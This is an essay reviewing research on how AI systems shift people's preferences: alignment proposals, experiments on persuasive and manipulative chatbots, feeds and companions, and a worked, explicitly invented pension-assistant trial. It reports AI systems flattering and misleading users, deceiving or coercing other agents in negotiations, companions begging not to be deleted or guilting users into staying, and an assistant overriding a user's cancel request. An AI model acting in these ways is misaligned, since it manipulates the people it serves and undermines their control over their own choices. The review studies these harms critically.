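Kanwal and Tran hold that AI systems cannot avoid influencing preferences, and object that following Carroll and colleagues' strictest standard would often mean doing nothing. In January 2026 they proposed "Constructive Alignment", which sets limits on how a system may change people over time and lets it pursue their well-being within those limits. Their model separates a person's beliefs from her preferences. It also separates the actions the system learns to take from the features of the interaction that designers and institutions control, such as how options are framed.

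They suggest five limits:

- **Inner coherence:** the system should not stir up lasting conflict between layers of a person's preferences, such as her passing wants and her long-term values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end of the period, she should not reject the course that events took.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
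- **Epistemic integrity:** the system should not add to the factual errors on which her preferences rest.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Using several limits together can catch problems that one would miss. In the news example, the outraged reader gives her two evenings 32 points and would not want them back, so the app satisfies the limit of reflective endorsement. That limit relies on her preferences at the end of the period, so it has the same weakness as scoring by final preferences. If the app outraged her with false stories, the limit on factual errors would rule that out. If every story was true but infuriating, preventing the outrage would depend mainly on bounded influence.

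Someone has to supply the numbers that limit depends on. Serving outrage changed the reader's valuation of outrage by 10 points and of varied news by 6, a total of 16. That is within an influence budget of 20 but over a budget of 10. The baseline matters as much as the budget. Her valuations have moved 16 points compared with those of a reader who has no app, but may not have moved at all compared with those of a reader whose rival app also serves outrage.

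Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baseline, the budget or how to measure change. They call these "modeling decisions" and say that each reflects normative commitments as well as facts. They suggest that a tutoring system might use a human tutor as its baseline, and that systems with more influence should meet stricter requirements. They think comparison with no intervention is the wrong standard when a person's preferences are already developing harmfully, as in addiction. The system may then need to intervene, and somebody has to decide whose preferences are developing harmfully.

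The proposal does not say who should make these decisions. The app's developer understands the system best, but if it earns more from outraged readers, it has a reason to choose a generous budget and a baseline that makes the app look good. Outside experts could check the limit on factual errors, since Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreement from it. Experts have no similar authority over how much a reader's tastes may change. The reader could set that budget herself if the developer explained it and did not preselect a figure.

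Some budgets have to be the same for everyone, for instance if the app's effect on its readers could decide an election. Users could vote on a shared budget, but after a year of outrage they might accept a larger one than they would have at the start. The vote would be more trustworthy if it took place before the launch and included people who never use the app but are affected by it.

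## Experiments and usage data on how AI systems shift people's views

Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot could learn to mislead and flatter simulated users to win their approval. Studies of real people leave little doubt that AI systems can change what someone chooses or says they think. Few of them measure lasting harm to the capacity to form preferences, which is the harm that would make an influence undue.

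Persuasion is not in itself undue influence, so a change of mind is not evidence of such harm. Jones and Bergen (2024) admit in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that there may be no sharp line between rational persuasion and manipulation, for instance when someone selects true facts to support a case. An effect size measures only how far people's views moved, so one has to look at how the experiment was set up to judge whether they moved for good reasons.

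### Ordinary nudges

Researchers disagree about how strong nudges were before AI. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants and estimated an average effect of d = 0.43. Here d is the difference between the nudged and comparison groups' average results, divided by how widely individual results vary. At 0.43, the average person in the nudged group would score higher than about two thirds of the comparison group.

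Journals publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones, so an average of published results tends to be too high. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this bias in their own data. In a reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed those data with methods that correct for it and found an average effect of 0.04, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.14. Results still differed widely between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does very little.

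Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided publication bias in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) by collecting the trials that two American "nudge units" had run, published or not. The 126 trials covered about 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. The units mostly redesigned letters and e-mails and seldom tested defaults, so the lower figure is a poor guide to their effect. Most research of this kind records what people did on one occasion, such as whether they enrolled or paid, but not what they preferred before or afterwards.

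### Writing assistants that take a side

An assistant that completes people's sentences can influence them while they are working out what they think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant changed both the opinions that 500 independent judges found in the posts and the answers the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

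A follow-up to this study, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, appeared in Science Advances in March 2026. It reported two experiments with 2,582 people in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes them in detail. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided, a second received suggestions from a language model that favoured testing, and a third read a list of the model's arguments before writing without help. On a five-point scale, the second group ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position than the first. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words.

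The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the suggestions. If the suggestions had worked only by informing people, the list would probably have worked about as well, so this is some evidence that writing with the assistant influenced people in some way other than by giving them reasons. It is not conclusive, because people may pay more attention to an argument that appears in the middle of their own sentence. Williams-Ceci says the experiments were not designed to find the mechanism. People might infer their opinion from what they have just written, or change it to match.

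In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who had a biased assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its position, while the comparison group did not. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it immediately afterwards made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The researchers measured opinions soon after the writing, so the experiments do not show whether the change lasts.

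*Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on interviews with 19 writers and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions, helps explain why people notice so little. The writers felt fully in control, and in one sense they were, because they accepted only ideas they agreed with. But the assistant had selected the ideas they considered. Like the traveller whose assistant never lists the night train, they were choosing from an incomplete set of options, in this case arguments. The analysis is not strictly causal, and its findings apply mainly to assistants that push an opinion.

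### Assistants instructed to steer a choice

A shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) closely resembles the case of the travel consultant. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose one book from a real catalogue to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading language models.

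| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book (95% interval) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% (18.3–26.5) | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% (22.5–31.2) | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% (56.4–65.9) | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% (50.6–60.4) | 35.1% |
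| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% (35.9–45.5) | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time.

Changing the order of the books, a classic nudge, had little effect. Most of the shift came from what the chatbot said. Because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, the chatbot's promotion of them could not depend on whether they suited the reader better than the others. The researchers had deliberately created the insensitivity to reasons at issue in the argument about rational control. Disclosure gave little protection, since the labels and the warning did not reduce the shift by a statistically significant amount.

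Salvi and colleagues also tested how firmly people stood by their choices. Participants could keep the book or take a dollar, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade. In the search group it fell by 1.2 points, a drop that could be chance.

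Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot produced real conviction. But the participants were comparing the book with a dollar, and someone may reasonably prefer her book to a dollar while still wishing she had picked a different one. A stricter version would have let people return to the catalogue after the disclosure. Even then, a reader who kept her book might have been relying on the chatbot's description of it. The experiment is strong evidence about a real, low-stakes choice, but weaker evidence about what readers wanted.

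In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that did not exist or a habit of blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent and rated them again. One version of the agent tried to help. A second had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a list of established psychological tactics.

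In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases with the second agent and 41.5 per cent with the third, compared with 12.8 per cent with the helpful one. In the financial problems, they did so in about 60 per cent of cases with the two manipulative agents. The figure for the helpful agent is 35.8 per cent in the paper's abstract but 28.3 per cent in its results section, so the size of the difference is uncertain, though it is large either way. The list of tactics made little difference to these rates, which suggests that a company would not need expertise in psychology to get a similar result.

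At least three quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative agent still called it helpful, so users' satisfaction is weak evidence that they weren't manipulated. However, the problems were hypothetical and participants didn't risk losing money or a friend. People may follow advice more readily when a mistake has no real consequences. Participants also gave their ratings right after the conversation, so the ratings do not show that anyone acquired a lasting preference for bad products.

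### Assistants and agents that act for people

An assistant can also affect the outcome of a request without changing the user's mind. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied assistants that override a user's current request because of what they inferred about her from earlier exchanges. In an experiment with 360 people, one version of the assistant was told to cancel but wrote a letter of suspension instead. Of the participants given this version, 75 per cent sent the letter, including 11 who said they still wanted to cancel. When another version objected openly, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent carried out the instruction.

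For the 11, the assistant took away their control over the action without changing their preference. The others who sent the letter may have changed their minds when they read it, or settled for it. Yang's comparison somewhat supports the earlier conjecture that an open obstacle does less damage than a hidden one. Someone who is refused knows that she has not yet got what she asked for.

One person's AI agent may put pressure on another person's. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested this in a simulated negotiation over a meeting time. They used 18 pairings of language models and planned 100 negotiations for each pairing in each condition. In the comparison condition, the researchers told the first agent to negotiate fairly for its user. In the other conditions, they told it to persuade, deceive or coerce the second agent. To coerce, it could use tools that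 imposed penalties, and some models threatened to file a negative report on the other agent.

An agent that negotiated fairly won its user's favourite time in only 2.7 per cent of runs. The figure rose to 36.3 per cent with persuasion, 53.5 per cent with coercion and 69.7 per cent with deception. But 34.9 per cent of negotiations with persuasion and 44.7 per cent of those with coercion ended without a meeting, compared with 13.4 per cent of those with deception. Coercion might have failed less often if the researchers had allowed as many turns as in the other conditions. The agent scored 1 for the favourite time, 0.5 for an acceptable one and 0 for an inconvenient one or no meeting. Deception raised its average score by 0.29, while persuasion and coercion produced little gain.

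No human took part in these negotiations, so they provide no evidence that anyone's preferences changed. They are still relevant to control, because deceiving a person's agent can defeat her preferences without changing them. If the travel consultant's agent acts on a lie about a client's diary, she may end up with a dawn meeting even though her preference against it is well reasoned, her own, and correctly recorded. Protecting her judgement would not help, because it is her agent that needs protection. The experiment does not show how often agents would behave like this without instructions.

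### Arguing with an AI system

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were writing to a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

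| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | Further points gained by AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7–9.7) |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1–7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3–7.5) |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1–6.1) |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5–5.7) |

The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best performers in every group except the ordinary online workers. The debaters helped choose the issues and had paid time to research them. During coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

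The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more material. Hackenburg and colleagues told them to provide information, the approach that *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had found most effective when it randomly assigned models to eight strategies. The average AI message was 294 words long and arrived within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

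People who change their minds after receiving more facts fit the account of well-reasoned preferences, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that persuasive AI could leave citizens better informed. But false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had made things up (r = 0.05).

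Participants may therefore have reasoned properly from what they read and still have moved in whatever direction the AI system was arguing. Levy's defence of nudges has the same weakness. To find out whether the new opinions responded to reasons, researchers would have to tell participants which claims were false and see who changed back. *DeliberationBench* (2026) instead compares how opinions change after a chat with an AI model and how they change in deliberative polls, where people discuss an issue before giving their views.

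In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI system or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised donations by 21.3 per cent of the bonus and the fundraisers by 6.6 per cent, a difference of 14.7 percentage points (11.3–18.1). A choice over real money is better evidence than a rating, but people may give away a small bonus more easily than their savings.

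In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the policies again. Among these people, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4–3.3), and the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is consistent with zero. Neither effect on donations remained after about four and a half months.

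Most of the change had disappeared within a year, which is fairly reassuring for a single conversation. It is less reassuring for an assistant that someone consults every day, because each conversation could renew the effect before it fades. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

Warnings may help in some of these settings. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments. In the first, some participants saw a general warning before talking to a language model that argued with either facts or emotions. The second tested a general and a more specific warning, and most participants faced a model that argued against their initial belief. The protection described in the paper's title contrasts with the autocomplete experiment, where warnings failed, possibly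 because a person who expects an argument can look for its weak points, whereas a writer is concentrating on her next sentence.

### Companion chatbots that discourage leaving

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, can try to influence users who say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined 1,200 real farewells on six popular apps. In roughly four out of ten, the chatbot answered with an emotional appeal, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The researchers then reproduced these replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults and compared them with ordinary goodbyes. People who received the appeals did up to 14 times as much in the app after saying goodbye as those who received ordinary replies.

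People who get an ordinary goodbye write almost nothing more, so even a few extra messages from people urged to stay can multiply the total. People stayed mainly out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. Someone who stays to argue with a chatbot that urges them not to leave has not come to prefer staying. The experiments therefore show pressure on people's behavior, and they cover only minutes.

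Yang collected 118 public reports, in English and Chinese, of AI assistants and companions whose behaviour involved their shared history with the user or interfered with what the user wanted. Some users said that a companion had begged them not to delete it. Others described role-playing software that wrote the user's character as staying after the user had decided the character would leave. Yang searched specifically for such complaints, so the collection cannot show how common they are. The apps may also have been built to keep users for commercial reasons unrelated to the shared history.

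### Social media feeds

Feeds influence people by selecting what they see, and experiments on feeds run longer than most chatbot studies. In 2023, researchers working with Meta reported that replacing the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones for three months had no detectable effect on users' political attitudes. Two later experiments on the platform X found effects.

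In the first, published in Science in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 American election campaign. For ten days, some participants saw less content expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and others saw more. Compared with people whose feeds were unchanged, those who saw less felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The average change was small, but the intervention was brief and altered only the ranking of posts.

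In a 2023 experiment published in Nature in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on matters such as policy priorities and the war in Ukraine. People who switched in the other direction did not move back by a comparable amount. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with.

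The researchers explain this asymmetry by saying that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following them after it was switched off. This complicates the idea that one can identify an influence by removing it. If the consultant's assistant stopped ticking the box but she kept reading the travel newsletters it had signed her up for, her choices might stay the same, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the assistant had never affected them. The result also suggests why the earlier experiments with Meta found nothing, since they only switched the algorithm off for people who had already used it. It does not show that the new opinions were badly reasoned, because users may have found the new accounts convincing.

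### What happens in real conversations

In most of these experiments, the AI systems were told to steer people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful influence in ordinary use. The team, two of whose four members worked at the AI company Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They searched for conversations that might give users false beliefs, replace their value judgements with the assistant's, or lead them to act against their own values.

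The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each of the two appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software.

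In some of the severe cases, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting him. In others, it wrote a user's romantic messages over dozens of exchanges and told the user how long to wait before sending them. The main figures cover conversations that could do harm. Signs that the user had in fact adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations (0.045–0.052). Signs that the user had acted against their own values, such as regret about a message the assistant had written, appeared in 0.018 per cent (0.016–0.021). The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement, but a person whose values had shifted might have no regret to express.

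All these rates depend on automated classification. To protect privacy, the researchers used one Claude model to discard irrelevant conversations and another to rate the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The first model kept almost 90 per cent of the relevant conversations. When the researchers compared the second model's ratings with people's, over 95 per cent were within one level. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a rating of "severe" would pass where a person had said "moderate".

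Classification errors matter more when the cases being counted are rare. A rate of 0.076 per cent in 1.5 million conversations is about 1,140 cases. If the classifier had wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would have produced about 750 false cases, while missed severe conversations would lower the count. The narrow intervals around the rates account only for sampling error, not misclassification. The classifier was also Anthropic's own model assessing Anthropic's product, although the researchers have published the prompts they used.

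The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much difference the assistant made. A man who thinks his colleagues are spying on him, for example, might have found agreement on an internet forum if he had not asked Claude. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs up more often than average, which fits the worry that training on approval can reward harmful influence. The share of such conversations in the feedback data also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why.

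### Effects on the capacity to judge

Sharma and colleagues say their definition concerns "outcomes, not capacities". Someone who lets an assistant write a letter that misstates her views has lost something on that occasion, but she may be as able as ever to write her own. The other studies also provide little evidence about capacities, because they record a click, a rating or a donation, usually within an hour, and rarely check how people later decide without the AI system.

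In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of 12 faces were more happy or more sad overall. They began with a slight bias, which disappeared with practice. In the next 300 trials, they gave their own answer, then saw the answer of a biased AI system and could change theirs. They changed their answer 32.7 per cent of the time when the system's answer differed from theirs (standard error 2.3 points), and 0.3 per cent of the time when it matched.

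Changing an answer after seeing another opinion can be sensible, particularly for people who have been told that the system was trained for the task. More importantly, people's own judgements became more biased after they had worked with the system. They gave their first answer on each set of faces before seeing the system's, so the bias had become part of how they judged. This is closer to an effect on a lasting ability than anything in the studies of persuasion.

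Judging whether a set of faces looks sad is still quite different from forming preferences. The judgment has a correct answer, and practice had removed the same bias once before. A traveller who has adopted an assistant's idea of a good ticket has no correct answers to practise against, and no experiment described here followed people like her long enough to see whether they would recover.

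## How to assess whether an influence is undue

The simplest way to judge an influence is to ask the person influenced whether she approves of it. This is called an endorsement test, and it can rely on her approval before the influence, after it or both. Thaler and Sunstein used this standard when they wrote that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". The test leaves the judgment to the person whose life is affected. But an influence can also create the approval that is supposed to justify it, so endorsement can only be one piece of evidence among several.

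### Approval afterwards

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, thinks many cases are easy to judge. Edna, a professor, believes she should join her university's pension plan but has never got around to it. The university starts enrolling staff automatically, and she is very glad. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and he quits because he cannot bear the pictures of sick people on the new cigarette packets. Both wanted the result before the nudge and approve of it afterwards.

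Mary's case is harder because she approves of whichever health plan is the default. If the default is cheap and basic, she likes it and has no interest in switching, but if it is expensive and comprehensive, she prefers that one. Her approval therefore cannot help anyone choose between them. Sunstein thinks that somebody then has to ask directly which plan is better for her, or find out what well-informed people pick when they choose actively. He adds that the test would still exclude a plan that Mary came to dislike. In a reply, *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, the economist Robert Sugden (2017) maintains that *Nudge* switches between two readings of that phrase and would have been less persuasive if it had kept to one.

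An AI system that learns to produce approval could pass this test while doing harm. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than urging her to eat better. She ends up eating badly without guilt and approves of what the assistant did, though she might have been horrified when she gave the instruction.

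One could require the person's approval under better conditions. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes Thaler and Sunstein's test to depend on what she would say afterwards if she had all the relevant evidence, as much time as she needed and no irrational habits of thought. The test should also require that she be glad somebody nudged her, because a person can be pleased with a choice and still wish she had made it unaided. Many commercial nudges would fail under these conditions. The travel consultant, for example, might withdraw her approval once she learned about the commission.

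Checking whether people are glad of a nudge afterwards, and whether ignorance or bias explains their gladness, does not catch a change in values. In Pettigrew's example, "Happy Parent", someone prefers to remain childless but knows that if they adopted, they would love the child so much that they would prefer being a parent. The government nudges them into adopting. Afterwards they are glad, and neither ignorance nor bias explains it, so the nudge passes. Pettigrew thinks this is the wrong result, because the government pushed them towards a goal they did not have and relied on the push to give them that goal. He credits the objection to a 2019 paper by Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the test gives no unique answer for such life-changing experiences, since people might be happy with their choice either way.

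### Approval before and after

An obvious repair is to ask at both times. The nudge towards adoption then fails, and so does Alice's assistant. But Pettigrew has a second example, "Unhappy Parent", in which the repaired test goes wrong. His illustrative numbers for the value a person places on each life are as follows:

| Example | When asked | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
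| Happy Parent | Before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent | Before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent | After adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before adopting, by 128 to 120, and afterwards, by 12 to 8, so a nudge towards adopting passes the test. But it leads to a life they value at 12. If they had not adopted, their values would have stayed the same, and they would have had a life they valued at 120 and only slightly regretted.

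Pettigrew keeps the requirement of approval at both times but changes what the person consults. At each time she should consider the values of all her selves, past, present and future, and give each a weight. With two selves, the value of an outcome is

G = w × (value to her present self) + (1 − w) × (value to her future self)

where *w* is the weight of her present self. If *w* is three quarters, parenthood in the unhappy case scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Childlessness scores 120, because her values do not change if she remains childless. The nudge fails, as it should.

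With the same weights, however, parenthood in the happy case scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, and childlessness scores 12. The nudge that was supposed to be plainly wrong is now legitimate, and Pettigrew accepts this. The result hardly depends on the weights he picked, since parenthood scores higher before the adoption as long as the future self gets more than one thirtieth of the total weight. Parenthood scores so well because of the 128, which exists only if the nudge works. On this rule, an assistant that made its users adore a product could pass more easily than one that made them like it.

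Pettigrew does offer some protection. A person may give no weight to a future self whose values she finds morally abhorrent, and little weight to one she does not recognise as herself. Whoever nudges her has to know these weights or, if she has never settled them, have strong evidence of how she would settle them. Few companies could show that they know this about their customers. He also thinks that a government abuses its power if it nudges people into ends they would not have set for themselves, and he suggests that the same may be true of any actor with great power over someone's life.

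Asking beforehand can also block a good influence. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who likes to talk on the phone while driving. Vivid warnings persuade him to stop, and he can no longer imagine why anyone would use a phone while driving. If someone had asked him earlier whether he wanted the warnings, he might well have refused. Carroll and colleagues' requirement that every version of a person approve would let Jonathan's earlier self veto the warnings.

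How Jonathan and Alice each came to approve of something matters more here than what they approve of, so an endorsement test cannot replace an examination of that process. The warnings drew Jonathan's attention to a danger he could check for himself, while the assistant chose whatever made Alice feel better. *Agentic preferences* (Fabian and Dold, 2023) takes a related approach, basing a conditional defence of nudges that shape preferences on how people learn what they prefer.

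### An order of questions

Someone assessing an influence could ask the following questions, starting with those that need only documents and interviews and ending with those that need experiments:

1. **Who is the system influencing, and towards what?** The answer should include people who never use it. Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, recommend that developers consult a wide range of stakeholders, including outside experts and rights groups, and do so repeatedly.
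2. **What is the baseline?** It could be life without the system, a neutral version of the system, or the advice of a competent person.
3. **What does refusal cost?** If refusing leaves someone with no acceptable alternative, the problem may be coercion, and better wording will not solve it.
4. **Does the effect depend on reasons or on irrelevant features?** One can change a fact that matters to people, then change only the order or the tone, and compare the results.
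5. **Whose interest does it serve?** The answer helps predict when the system will give bad advice.
6. **Do people endorse it?** The assessor should ask before and after, and ask about the method as well as the result.
7. **Do people reason as well later, without the system?** This is the most direct evidence about their preference-forming capacity, and the slowest to collect.

The answers can't be added up into a score, since an influence that does well on six questions could still be undue because of the seventh, and one that impairs someone's judgement a little could be justified. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, make a similar point about the checklist they use to train engineers and reviewers. Critics of such lists fear that people will tick every box and assume they have met the requirement. Prégent and Grinbaum therefore deliberately leave theirs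 incomplete and have groups debate which problems are serious in the case before them.

### A trial of a pension assistant

Suppose a company offers an AI assistant that helps employees choose a pension fund, and the company earns more when they choose Fund A. Employees can pick any fund with one click and switch later at no charge, so they can easily refuse Fund A. The company has written two versions of the assistant. The neutral version describes all the funds in the same way. The steering version calls Fund A "the natural choice for people like you" and mentions the others briefly.

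An independent team randomly assigns 3,000 employees to three groups of 1,000. The first group gets the neutral wording and the second gets the steering wording. The third gets the steering wording after a notice that the assistant favours Fund A and that the company earns more from it. Fund A is chosen by 40 per cent of the first group, 58 per cent of the second and 45 per cent of the third. All these figures are invented.

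The effect of the steering is 58 − 40 = 18 percentage points. Chance alone would make two groups differ a little, so the team calculates the standard error of the difference:

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of about 4.3 points either way, so the interval runs from 13.7 to 22.3. Because the team assigned people at random, the wording is the only systematic difference between the groups. At least 180 people in every thousand would have chosen differently with the other wording. The number could be higher, since the steering might have put some people off Fund A while attracting others.

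Disclosure removes 58 − 45 = 13 of the 18 points, again with a margin of about 4.3. Much of the effect therefore depended on people not knowing the purpose of the wording. Some may have taken "the natural choice for people like you" as impartial advice. The notice gave people a fact that the steering version had left out, and they treated it as relevant.

The 13 points could exaggerate this. Pettigrew observes that people who learn of a nudge may choose something else to thwart it, or choose at random to avoid feeling like dupes. To check, the team could give another group the neutral wording with a notice that the company earns more from Fund A. If 36 per cent of that group chose the fund instead of 40, the notice would explain about 4 of the 13 points, assuming that it puts off as many people with either wording.

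Five points remain after disclosure, with an interval from 0.7 to 9.3, but this does not make the remaining influence legitimate. Some employees may not have read the notice. Others may have read it and still believed a false claim that it did not correct, or accepted Fund A because they were tired. Disclosure would not weaken a threat at all, since a robber's victim already knows what the robber wants. If all 18 points had remained, the team still could not have told whether the assistant had a good argument or a method of persuasion that people cannot resist even when they know about it. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, warnings did not change how far people's opinions moved.

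The team can distinguish these possibilities by changing a reason that bears on the choice. Suppose it repeats the neutral and steering versions with new groups of 1,000, but raises Fund A's yearly fee, which both versions display, from 0.2 to 1 per cent. An employee with £50,000 in savings would then pay another £400 a year.

| Share choosing Fund A | Low fee | High fee | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
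| Neutral wording | 40% | 22% | 18 points |
| Steering wording | 58% | 55% | 3 points |

Many people drop the fund when it becomes a worse deal if the wording is neutral, but hardly anyone does if the wording steers them towards it. The gap of 15 points, with a margin of about 6, measures how much the steering wording weakened the effect of a reason that employees recognise on what they choose. If the assistant had recommended Fund A only while it was cheap, the share of people choosing it would have fallen more than under neutral wording. The team would have to run this part with practice accounts, or correct the fee before any money moved, and people may be less careful when nothing is at stake.

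### Checking for vulnerable people

An average of 18 points could mean that the wording moved everyone a little or moved a few people a lot. Suppose 100 people in each of the original groups had recently lost a partner.

| Number choosing Fund A | Neutral | Steering | Steering, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 recently bereaved | 40 | 85 | 80 |
| 900 others | 360 | 495 | 370 |
| All 1,000 | 400 | 580 | 450 |

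The steering moved bereaved employees by 45 points and everybody else by 15. The notice cut the effect on the others to about one point but barely changed the effect on the bereaved. The bereaved were a tenth of the employees, yet they accounted for four of the five points that remained in the overall effect after the notice. A company that looked only at the totals might have kept the wording, added the notice and considered the problem solved.

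The team has to decide before it sees the results which groups to examine. If it compares twenty groups that do not really differ, about one will seem to differ by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Estimates for small groups are also imprecise. The margin of error for the bereaved is about 12 points either way, so the team can tell that the effect on them is large but not exactly how large.

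Choosing groups by age or medical diagnosis could miss the people most at risk. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that vulnerability depends more on a person's situation than on the kind of person they are. Someone may become vulnerable after a divorce or the loss of a job, and may be easier to mislead about some subjects than others. They would keep group membership as one clue among several, and think it indispensable for children, whose risk often does not show in what they type. For the pension trial, this means asking about recent events as well as age, and repeating the check after launch because the people in difficulty will have changed.

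### Testing judgement without the assistant

The trial so far measures one choice. To find out whether the assistant impaired anyone's capacity to form preferences, the team has to see how people choose without it.

Suppose the employees use their version of the assistant for six months, for savings and insurance as well as pensions. The team then takes it away and asks each person to say what she wants from a savings account and pick one of several unfamiliar accounts. Next, the team changes a fact that matters to her stated aim. For example, if she said she might need the money soon, her chosen account now charges a penalty for early withdrawal. The team measures the share of people who reconsider and switch to an account that better suits their own aim. The team does not have to decide which aim is best.

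If 70 per cent of the neutral group and 62 per cent of the steering group do so, the 8-point difference would be evidence of a lasting impairment. The margin of error is about 4 points if everybody returns. If many people drop out, the result is less reliable, because those who have lost confidence in their own judgement may be the least willing to return for a test.

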